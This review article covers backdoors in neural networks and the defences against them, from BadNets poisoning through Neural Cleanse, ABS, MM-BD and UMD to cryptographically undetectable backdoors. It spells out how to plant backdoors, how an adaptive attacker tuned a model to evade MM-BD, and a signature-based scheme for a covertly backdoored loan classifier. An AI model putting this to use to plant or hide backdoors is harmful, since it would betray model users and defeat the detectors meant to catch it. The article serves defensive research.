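# Detecting and repairing backdoors in neural networks without labelled data

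## Backdoors and the defences that needed labelled data, 2017 to 2021

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. For example, a road-sign classifier could pass every ordinary test but mistake a stop sign with a yellow note on it for a speed-limit sign. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data. They can do this because few users train a large network entirely themselves. Many hire a training service, gather data from the web or download a finished model. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute much of the risk to growing data needs, which lead organisations to automate and outsource data collection until no trusted person checks the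 data.

Someone who receives a suspect network may want to detect a backdoor, which means finding out whether the network has one and which answer it forces. Or they may want to repair the network so that the trigger stops working while ordinary performance stays the same. Most of the early defences assumed that the defender had some clean images labelled with their correct classes. Label-free methods now rival some of these defences, but later authors still compare their own methods against them. The individual steps of the early defences also show how much they depended on labels.

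### How a poisoned training set plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until the outputs match the labels in a training set. An attacker who can alter that set can therefore train the network to follow a rule of their choice. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that this takes little effort. They copied a random fraction of the training images, stamped a trigger on the copies, gave them the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and added them to the set. They then trained the network more or less as usual.

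Their simplest case used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a trigger of one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to classify the first digit as the second when the pixel was bright. The networks failed to output the second digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned images, and sometimes lower. Poisoned copies making up 10% of the training set were enough to produce these results.

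The target class is the class that a backdoored network assigns to triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, the network assigns every triggered input to the same target class. The 90 digit attacks were narrower, since each affected only one source digit. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target class. Gu and colleagues built one that turned every digit *i* into *i* + 1. The network followed this rule on more than 99% of triggered images and made slightly fewer mistakes on clean digits than the baseline network without a backdoor.

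Road signs were a less artificial test. The triggers were stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying them as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. A backdoored detector also classified a real stop sign near the authors' office, with a Post-it note on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived retraining. When the authors retrained the last layers of a poisoned American detector on clean Swedish signs, the new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

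Two numbers describe all of this. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, leaving out those that already belong to the target class, that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs of other classes that the model assigns to the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs of other classes}}$$

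Excluding images that already belong to the target class can change the attack success rate (ASR) by several percentage points. For example, a test might add the trigger to 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, with "aeroplane" as the target class. If a repaired model classifies 118 of them as aeroplanes, and 97 of those really do show aeroplanes, the ASR is 21/900, or 2.3%. Counting every image would give 11.8%, and even a model that never had a backdoor would score about 10%. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, make the exclusion explicit for all-to-one attacks. Some earlier papers report the fraction of all triggered test images that are classified as the target class, so a difference of a few points between two papers may come only from how they count.

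High accuracy on clean images hides the backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user tests the model on a private validation set that the attacker never sees, and accepts it if accuracy is high enough. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test cannot detect the backdoor.

### What the defender may hold

Catching the backdoor takes something more than a validation score, and what is possible depends on what the defender has. From most to least:

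| What the defender holds | Correct classes | Triggers among the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The training set | Present, though the attacker may have altered some | Possibly many |
| A labelled clean set | Present | None, by assumption |
| An unlabelled clean set | Absent | None, by assumption |
| Unrelated images | Absent; the images may fit none of the model's classes | Very unlikely |
| A partly poisoned stream of inputs | Absent | Some, in unknown places |
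| The model alone | No inputs at all | No inputs at all |

Someone with the training set can look for the poisoned examples directly. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) does this by grouping examples according to the activity they cause in the network. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) covers both unlabelled clean images and unrelated ones. *MM-BD* (2022) detects backdoors from the model alone, but its repair step uses a small number of legitimate samples.

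The last four rows count as "unsupervised" because none of them supplies correct classes. The term fits the unlabelled clean set only loosely, because someone has vouched that no image in it carries a trigger. That amounts to a yes-or-no label on every image, and for repair it may well be more valuable than a class label. A defender can get passable class labels by running the suspect model on clean images, since a backdoored model with 94% clean accuracy classifies 94% of them correctly, but on triggered images the same model returns the attacker's answers.

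### Retraining and pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect model, training it a little longer on labelled clean images at a low learning rate. Every weight update requires labels because it depends on comparing the model's output with the correct class.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explained why fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. A backdoor often occupies neurons (the network's individual units) that stay dormant on clean inputs. The usual training algorithm changes only the weights of neurons that some input activates, so training on clean inputs leaves the backdoor's neurons unchanged. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser, and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign detector. But it completely removed a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses in a face recogniser. The explanation does not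 easily account for that result, which was an early hint that fine-tuning would be an inconsistent baseline for judging other defences.

Dormancy also suggests a remedy, which is to remove the idle neurons. Fine-Pruning goes as follows:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that extract visual features.
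2. Delete neurons one after another, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy on the validation set after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a set threshold.
4. Fine-tune what remains on labelled clean data.

The ranking in the first step needs clean inputs but no labels. The defender uses labels later, to measure accuracy when deciding where to stop and to fine-tune the network.

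Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning because they had found an attack that defeats pruning alone. Their "pruning-aware" attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, trains the poisoned behaviour into the smaller network, and then puts the deleted neurons back with lowered biases so that they stay inactive. The defender prunes these neurons and the backdoor survives. On the face recogniser, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning alone disabled the attack. Fine-tuning works well against this attacker because the backdoor now shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, so training on clean images changes their weights. With both steps, the attack success rate in the speech recogniser fell to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one. The rates stayed higher for the traffic-sign backdoor, at 28.8% and 36.6% respectively. That attack could succeed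 with any wrong answer, which is an easier goal than causing a particular one.

Fine-Pruning worked much less well for later groups, or at least much less consistently. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran it with 5% of the training data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten everyday classes, and the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.73% of the time. Wu and Wang used only 1% of the same data and reduced the attack success rate to 5.34%. The two groups used different networks. Li, Lyu and colleagues used a small one with few neurons in its last convolutional layer, and they suspected that benign and backdoor functions were too mixed there to separate.

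The results of fine-tuning vary just as widely. In Wu and Wang's experiments, doubling the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the ASR of one attack, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image, from 47.17% to 10.20%, but it also doubled the average loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 7 points. A claim that a defence beats fine-tuning therefore means little unless the fine-tuning settings are reported.

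### Reconstructing the trigger

Neither of these methods reveals whether a model has a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to detect backdoors by reconstructing the trigger. It takes a large change to make a clean model classify images of every other class as, say, aeroplanes, but if a backdoor targets that class, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. The defender can therefore compute, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign all images to that class, and look for a class whose patch is unusually small.

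For a candidate class $y_t$, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the model and $\Delta$ holds the colours of the patch. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which says how far the patch covers the image there. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model answers $y_t$, and $|m|$ adds up the mask values, so the second term punishes large patches. The authors adjusted $\lambda$ during the search to keep the patch effective on more than 99% of the images.

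The outlier test uses the median absolute deviation. Suppose seven classes need masks of size 20, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 20, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 14.8, which is 5.4 for the smallest mask and 1.3 for the next smallest. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

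In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The test also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face recogniser.

The defender can then repair the network in one of two ways. One is to prune the neurons that respond much more strongly to images with the reconstructed patch than to clean ones. The other is to make the network "unlearn" the patch by training it for one pass on 10% of the training data, with the patch stamped on a fifth of those images and their correct labels kept. Unlearning reduced the ASR to 6.7% or less in all six models. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four models poisoned with the BadNets method.

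Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has correctly labelled samples, but the search for a trigger hardly uses the labels. It needs clean images, which it pushes towards the same candidate class whatever they show. Unlearning does need the labels, because it trains the network to assign the correct class to images stamped with the trigger.

The method depends on the backdoored class being unusual and its trigger being small. On a dataset of German traffic signs, with 32-by-32-pixel images in 43 classes, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when more than eight classes had their own backdoors. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so there are no normal classes to compare against. Wang, Mei and colleagues later pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind assume the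 trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, raised a more practical objection, the number of images. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a trigger covering 6% of the picture, they found that Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoored models. With one image per class it detected 20%. Their own method, whose initials stand for Artificial Brain Stimulation, makes do with one image per class by looking inside the network:

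1. Run each image through the network, then pick one neuron, hold the rest of its layer fixed, and vary its activation while recording the score of every class.
2. For each neuron and class, note the smallest lift in score over all images that belong to other classes. Rank neurons by the gap between the class they lift most and the runner-up, and keep the top ten.
3. For each of these, search for an input pattern that drives the neuron up while disturbing its neighbours as little as possible.
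4. Stamp the pattern on images that the search did not use. If it sends nearly all of them to one class, treat the model as backdoored.

The second step distinguishes a hijacked neuron, which raises the score of one class on every image, from a neuron for an ordinary feature, which tends to raise the scores of several classes or to have an effect only on some images. The method uses labels only in this step, to skip images that already belong to the class being tested, and the model's own predictions would presumably work instead.

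Liu and colleagues tested ABS, which detects backdoors but does not repair them, on 177 backdoored and 144 benign models. The triggers it reconstructed from backdoored models nearly always worked on at least 90% of the test images, and the lowest rate was 77%. Rates for benign models were mostly lower but reached 80%. One benign model scored high because the search had reconstructed deer antlers, which appear on enough of the deer in CIFAR-10 that pasting them on other images makes the model answer "deer". ABS assumes that a single neuron can activate the backdoor and that the trigger works on any input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break both assumptions.

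### Repair with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images

By 2021 the aim had shifted to repairing a model without finding the trigger, using as few labelled images as possible. Li and colleagues started from the observation that fine-tuning weakens a backdoor even when it does not remove it. They fine-tuned a copy of the suspect network, the teacher, on labelled clean images. Then they trained the original network, the student, on the same images to give the correct classes and to match the teacher's internal activity.

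What the student has to match is an attention map, a picture of where in the image a layer is most active. For a layer with $C$ channels, each a grid of activations $F_i$, the map is $\mathcal{A}(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$. In a backdoored network that receives a triggered image, the map lights up over the trigger. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2,$$

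with $T$ for teacher, $S$ for student, and $l$ running over groups of layers. The first term, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary classification loss and needs the correct class $y$. The attention term needs only clean inputs. Labels thus come in twice, once to make the teacher and once in the first term.

With 5% of the training data, Neural Attention Distillation lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22% and clean accuracy by 2.66 points, while fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 37.36%. With 1% of the data, Neural Attention Distillation left an average ASR of 35.93%. These figures are flattering because the experiments used a different value of $\beta$ for each attack, and a real defender does not know which attack they face. The recommended way to choose $\beta$ is to raise it until clean accuracy drops too far, but measuring clean accuracy also takes labelled images. Xia,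 Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that the method still left a non-negligible ASR and lowered accuracy, and reported large improvements by also matching the relations between attention maps.

Wu and Wang went back to pruning, with a better way to choose the neurons. They had noticed that if one multiplies a network's weights and biases by factors slightly above or below 1, picking the factors that do the most damage, a backdoored network collapses sooner than a clean one. Most of its mistakes, moreover, go to the attacker's target class, with no trigger in sight. The perturbation wakes the dormant backdoor neurons. A defender can therefore look for the neurons whose removal makes the network hard to upset in this way:

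$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ neurons, $m$ is a mask with one value per neuron, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the harmful perturbations, of size at most $\epsilon$. Each round of Adversarial Neuron Pruning takes one step to make the perturbations more harmful and one step to adjust the mask to counter them. After 2,000 rounds the defender deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The method needs little data because it fits only one value per neuron, and the ResNet-18 in the main experiments has only 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights.

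The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error on labelled clean images, and it appears in both terms. Of all the methods here, this one seems the hardest to use without labels, because even its search for suspicious neurons works by making the network misclassify images whose classes the defender knows.

With 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the ASR fell below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 points on average. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate lowered ASR almost as much in the same experiments, so pruning's main advantage was that it preserved more clean accuracy. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, required half the usual perturbation size $\epsilon$ before the procedure would converge. On ResNet-18 at the usual $\epsilon$, taking ten perturbation steps per round instead of one raised the blended-pattern attack's final ASR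 from 0.46% to 31.34%, apparently because too many neurons then looked suspicious.

### Why a downloaded model often comes without labelled data

Five hundred labelled images are easy to obtain when the classes are cats, ships and lorries. A user who hires a training service can also provide them easily, having supplied the training set. Someone who downloads a finished model has more difficulty, because publishers often withhold training data that contains personal information or belongs to someone else. Gu and colleagues expected models in public repositories to come with training and validation sets, but Liu and colleagues found while building ABS that many published models came with very few sample inputs, for example one test image per class.

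Creating a new labelled set can also be impractical. One of the face recognisers in the ABS experiments distinguishes 2,622 people and was trained on 2.6 million photographs. Neural Attention Distillation used 5% of the training data on CIFAR-10. The same share here would be about 130,000 photographs, each correctly labelled with the name of someone the user has probably never met. Any samples supplied with the model come from the same party as the model, so if that party is the attacker, the user cannot rely on the labels being right or the images being clean.

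## Detecting a backdoor from the trained model alone, from 2022

A user who distrusts the images supplied with a model can still test it on inputs they generate. The earliest detectors that worked without real data generated substitute images, then searched for a trigger much as Neural Cleanse does. MM-BD, from 2022, needs neither realistic images nor a reconstructed trigger, and on standard attacks it outperformed detectors that used clean images. However, an attacker who knows the test can train a model to evade it, and in the same year cryptographers built backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

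### Stand-in images

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) obtained its replacement images by model inversion, which starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Repeating this for every class gives a labelled stand-in dataset.

They then trained a generator, a second network that takes random noise and a class *t* and produces a perturbation to add to the stand-in images. The training rewarded perturbations that made the suspect model predict *t* and penalised those above a set size. Finally, they used a version of Neural Cleanse's outlier test to flag any class whose perturbation was unusually small compared with those of the other classes. They describe the method as needing only the model's confidence scores, although training a generator through a fixed network ordinarily requires gradients too.

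The test flagged all five backdoored models and none of their clean counterparts. Because one generator serves every class, it ran 9.7 times faster than Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser with 2,622 classes, though it was slower on a digit classifier with ten. It found backdoors that sent triggered digits to any of three or five target classes, but missed one with seven. Chen and colleagues repaired the models without real images by retraining them on stand-in images stamped with generated triggers, which lowered the attack success rate from above 97% to below 10%.

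Five backdoored models is a small sample, and DeepInspect still assumes that the trigger is small. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) notes this assumption and that DeepInspect requires training a new model. It proposes a detector called TND, which measures how easily small optimised changes push inputs into each class. One version of TND is for defenders who have a few images, and another is for those who have none.

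### Why a backdoor inflates one class's margin

MM-BD looks for a different trace. A classifier gives each class a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. The margin of a class on some input is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The maximum margin statistic is the largest margin that any input can produce for that class, however little the input resembles a photograph:

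$$r_c = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \Big[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big]$$

Here $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. *MM-BD* relies on the observation that this number tends to be much larger for a backdoor's target class than for other classes.

The proposed explanation is that the network overfits to the trigger because it is the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, so a network has to learn "bird" from features that vary. Overfitting to the trigger would raise the target class's logit and lower the others. Both effects were examined in a classifier with a one-pixel backdoor targeting "deer", by searching for an input that maximised the deer logit alone. The other classes' logits fell much further than in a clean classifier, although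 the search was not set up to lower them.

A linear model makes the argument more exact. Suppose $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$, and that training gives every image's labelled class a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a clean image $x_s$ of class $s$, and add a trigger $v$ that turns it into a training example of the target class $t$. Then

$$w_s \cdot x_s - w_t \cdot x_s \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad w_t \cdot (x_s + v) - w_s \cdot (x_s + v) \ge \tau,$$

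and adding the two gives $w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and then build an equal lead for the target, so by itself it carries at least twice the margin that training demands of an ordinary image. This is a motivation more than a proof. It compares lower bounds, and a clean class in a deep network could have a maximum margin well above either of them.

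### From random images to a p-value

The detection procedure has five steps:

1. For each class, start from an image of random pixels and change it step by step in the direction that increases the class's margin, moving any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. Stop when the margin has almost ceased to change.
2. Repeat this from 30 random images, because a single search can get stuck on a minor peak, and keep the largest margin.
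3. Set aside the largest of the $K$ classes' statistics, $r_{\max}$. Fit a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve restricted to positive numbers, to the other $K-1$. This is the null distribution $H_0$, an estimate of how margins vary among classes without a backdoor.
4. Compute $p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$, where $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the probability that a margin drawn from the null distribution is no larger than $r_{\max}$.
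5. If $p$ is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the largest statistic as its target.

The power in the fourth step is needed because some class always has the largest margin, even in a clean model. For example, suppose a model has 11 classes, and the ten smaller margins average 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. A Gamma distribution with that mean and spread has 99.9% of its probability below 74.7 and 99% below 67.9. If the remaining class has a margin of 74.7, then $p = 1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.010$, and the test reports a backdoor. If its margin is 67.9, then $p = 1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$, and the test reports nothing, because the largest of ten margins drawn from this distribution would exceed 67.9 almost 10% of the time. The threshold rises with the number of classes. To be reported, the largest margin must lie above 99.49% of the null distribution with 11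 classes, and above 99.95% with 100.

Searching for the largest margin also works better than searching for the largest logit and measuring the margin there. In a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the input that maximised the logit for "plunger" gave "drumstick" a similarly high score. Measured this way, many classes would have tiny margins because a similar class also scores highly, and the few classes without a similar one would look like outliers.

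### Detection rates and false alarms

The experiments used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes), ResNet-34 for TinyImageNet and MobileNet for German traffic signs. They tested five triggers: a barely visible chessboard over the whole image, one brightened pixel, a patch of noise, a patch of a single colour, and a noise patch blended faintly into the picture. On CIFAR-10, each trigger came in two forms, one affecting a single source class and the other affecting every class except the target. The results below are averages over 30 models for each of these ten attacks and 30 clean models. PT-RED is a detector that reconstructs triggers by assuming they are faint changes added to the image.

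| Detector | Clean images per class | Backdoors detected, with the right target | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 69% | 43% | 308 s |
| ABS | 1 | 67% | 7% | 50 s |
| PT-RED | 100 | 58% | 23% | 343 s |
| TND | 5 | 33% | 50% | 592 s |
| MM-BD | 0 | 91% | 13% | 27 s |

The comparison favoured the older detectors, because their thresholds were set to maximise their performance. Much of the difference in results comes from assumptions about the trigger. When the attack covered all source classes, Neural Cleanse found 97% of the noise-patch backdoors but only 37% of the one-pixel ones, while PT-RED found all of the one-pixel backdoors and 13% of the noise patches. MM-BD found every model in both groups. It did less well when the backdoor affected only one source class, detecting 85% of those models against 98% of the others. It also did less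 well on the chessboard trigger, missing four of ten such models on CIFAR-100.

A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged between 11% and 13%. The paper attributes the excess to having only ten classes, which leaves nine statistics for fitting the null distribution. Leaving out the largest statistic probably adds to the excess, because in a clean model that statistic belongs to the null distribution, and the fitted tail is too thin without it. There were no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, where the fit uses far more classes.

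False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If ten of every thousand downloaded models had a backdoor, a detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 11% would produce about nine correct alarms and 110 false ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms on CIFAR-10 while still catching 82% of the backdoors, so that setting seems better for screening.

MM-BD detected backdoors with several kinds of trigger that earlier detectors could not reconstruct. It found ten out of ten backdoors that warp the image slightly and eight out of ten whose trigger differs from image to image. It was less reliable when the attack itself was weaker. Against a poisoning method that leaves all labels correct, MM-BD detected all ten backdoored models when the attack success rate was 94%, but only six of ten at 65% and one of ten at 11%. The misses at 65% matter because a backdoor that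 works two times in three could still be useful to an attacker.

### Evading the test, and setting it off by accident

The method's developers also tried to evade it. They fine-tuned a backdoored model on the poisoned data with an extra penalty on the target class's maximum margin. A strong enough penalty hid the backdoor but moderately reduced accuracy and attack success. A better version lowered the target's margin while raising the margins of all other classes. That model kept a clean accuracy of 88.75% and an attack success rate of 96.04%, and its p-value of 0.34 was far too high for the method to flag it.

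*MM-BD* presents the long training time as a deterrent. One pass through the data took 642 minutes with the better version, whereas ordinary training took 35 minutes in total. But the attacker has to train the model only once and can then distribute it indefinitely, and eleven hours on a single graphics card is not a serious obstacle. The attacker does need full control of training, which someone who only slips images into a public dataset does not have.

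A clean model can also have an inflated margin if its training set is severely imbalanced. In tests with classifiers trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 that had 1,000 images in each class except "truck", which had more, moderate imbalance caused no false alarms, but severe imbalance did. The method still detected a backdoor when the poisoned training set had exactly 4,000 images per class, with a p-value of 0.00000027, so imbalance does not explain its successes.

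A harder problem arises when the network can recognise a class from one small, constant feature. Such a feature acts as a trigger that nobody planted, like the deer antlers that misled ABS. Researchers call this an intrinsic backdoor, and *MM-BD* describes ruling it out as an open problem. Intrinsic backdoors probably explain the method's weaker results on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space and often contain such features naturally. MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored point-cloud models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones, but it made no mistakes on 20 speech-recognition models.

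### Backdoors with several target classes

An all-to-all attack inflates the margin of every class, so MM-BD, like Neural Cleanse, has no normal classes to compare against. In the MM-BD paper's comparison of ten all-to-all models with ten clean ones, a fixed threshold still separated the inflated margins from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, setting that threshold requires clean models for the same task, and a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

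*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) detects backdoors with any number of source classes, each with its own target, as long as all of them share one trigger. It reconstructs a separate trigger for every ordered pair of classes, such as "cat to ship", and then tests whether the trigger found for one pair also works for another. The transferability from pair $(s, t)$ to pair $(s', t')$ is the share of class-$s'$ images that the first pair's trigger makes the model classify as $t'$. If both pairs belong to the same backdoor, their reconstructed triggers should resemble the attacker's real one, so each should work for the other pair. There is no such reason to expect triggers to transfer between pairs outside the backdoor.

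The detector starts with the two pairs whose triggers transfer best and adds others one at a time, to form a group whose triggers transfer well to each other's pairs and poorly to pairs outside the group. It then checks whether the group's triggers are unusually small compared with the rest, using a threshold that rises with the number of pairs. For ten classes there are 90 pairs, and if the group contains ten of them, its score must be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median of the other 80. The transferability step is essential, since a variant that used only trigger sizes flagged all ten clean models in one test.

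Across all-to-one, all-to-all and intermediate attacks, UMD detected an average of 91% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 91% on traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Neural Cleanse detected 31%, 42% and 30%. UMD flagged 10% of clean models on the first two datasets and 20% on the third.

Xiang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it uses no reference models. But it needs 10 to 20 clean, labelled images per class, so a defender who has only the network cannot use it. It also requires one reconstruction for each ordered pair of classes, and this number grows quickly, reaching 1,806 for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

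### Newer data-free detectors

Recent detectors differ in what they inspect. According to *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), FreeEagle analyses logits, BARBIE examines the network's internal representations, and DF-MREL measures the effect of masking some of the network's parameters. A simpler method, DQ, examines statistics of the last layer's weights. None of the four methods requires real images.

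Speed has become the main complaint. *Head Random Probing* and its companion, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), both criticise detectors that rely on gradient-based optimisation, which MM-BD uses to find each maximum margin. Half a minute is fast enough for a user checking one small model. But a repository checking 10,000 models with MM-BD on one graphics card would need about three days for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 58 days for TinyImageNet classifiers, which take over eight minutes each.

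A faster search still has the weakness that the adaptive attack exposed. Each of these detectors measures a side effect of the backdoor, and once the measurement is public, an attacker who controls training can try to suppress that side effect.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions it can go all the way. Their first construction uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a valid one. Take a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could proceed as follows:

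1. Train the classifier honestly, and generate a secret signing key and a public verification key.
2. Treat each application as two parts, a message and a slot for a signature. The slot might consist of the least significant digits of the numbers in the form.
3. Add a second circuit to the network that uses the public key to check whether the slot contains a valid signature of the message.
4. If the check fails, return the honest classifier's answer. If it succeeds, return the answer the company wants.
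5. Sell customers a small correction to their forms, which writes the right signature into the slot.

Valid signatures are so rare that ordinary applications essentially never contain one by chance. The bank can therefore test the model on as many applications as it likes and will see only the answers the original model would give. Finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. Even someone who collects many corrected applications learns nothing that helps to correct a new one.

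This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from the original by querying it. White-box undetectability is a stronger property, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart even when given all the weights. The signature construction is not designed to achieve this. An expert who read the weights might well notice a circuit for checking signatures, but would still not find a working trigger there. A search like MM-BD's, which climbs from random images, also has no realistic chance of finding a valid signature.

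Goldwasser and colleagues did achieve white-box undetectability for a simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big( 2\pi ( g_i \cdot x + b_i ) \big) \Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and then fits the $w_i$ to the data. The dishonest trainer does the same, but draws the vectors and the offsets $b_i$ from a distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding a small multiple of that direction to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing the tampered random numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume are hard. Even if the company proved to the bank that it had used the right algorithm on the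 right data, the backdoor would still be there, because the company tampered only with the random numbers.

A drawback of this construction is that the same small change works on every input, so anyone who learns it can use the backdoor. The proof also does not cover deep image classifiers, in which training changes every layer. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable from the weights and impossible for outsiders to copy.

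Most attacks on image classifiers work through poisoned training data, and the outlook for defenders is somewhat better against these. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from a given number of these examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models, an attack keyed to one secret position became more effective exactly as it became easier to reconstruct, and an attack based on a hard cryptographic problem did not work at all.

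The result gives little direct help to someone who has only a downloaded model. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than finding out whether a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the obvious remedy, a little more training, can fail completely. An attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient-based training never changes its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

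Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their alternative to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. It comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 80, and has the program compute 37 + 80, which gives 17, and 25 − 80, which gives 45. The program then adds 17 and 45 to get 62. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the calculation with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 37 + 25 would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

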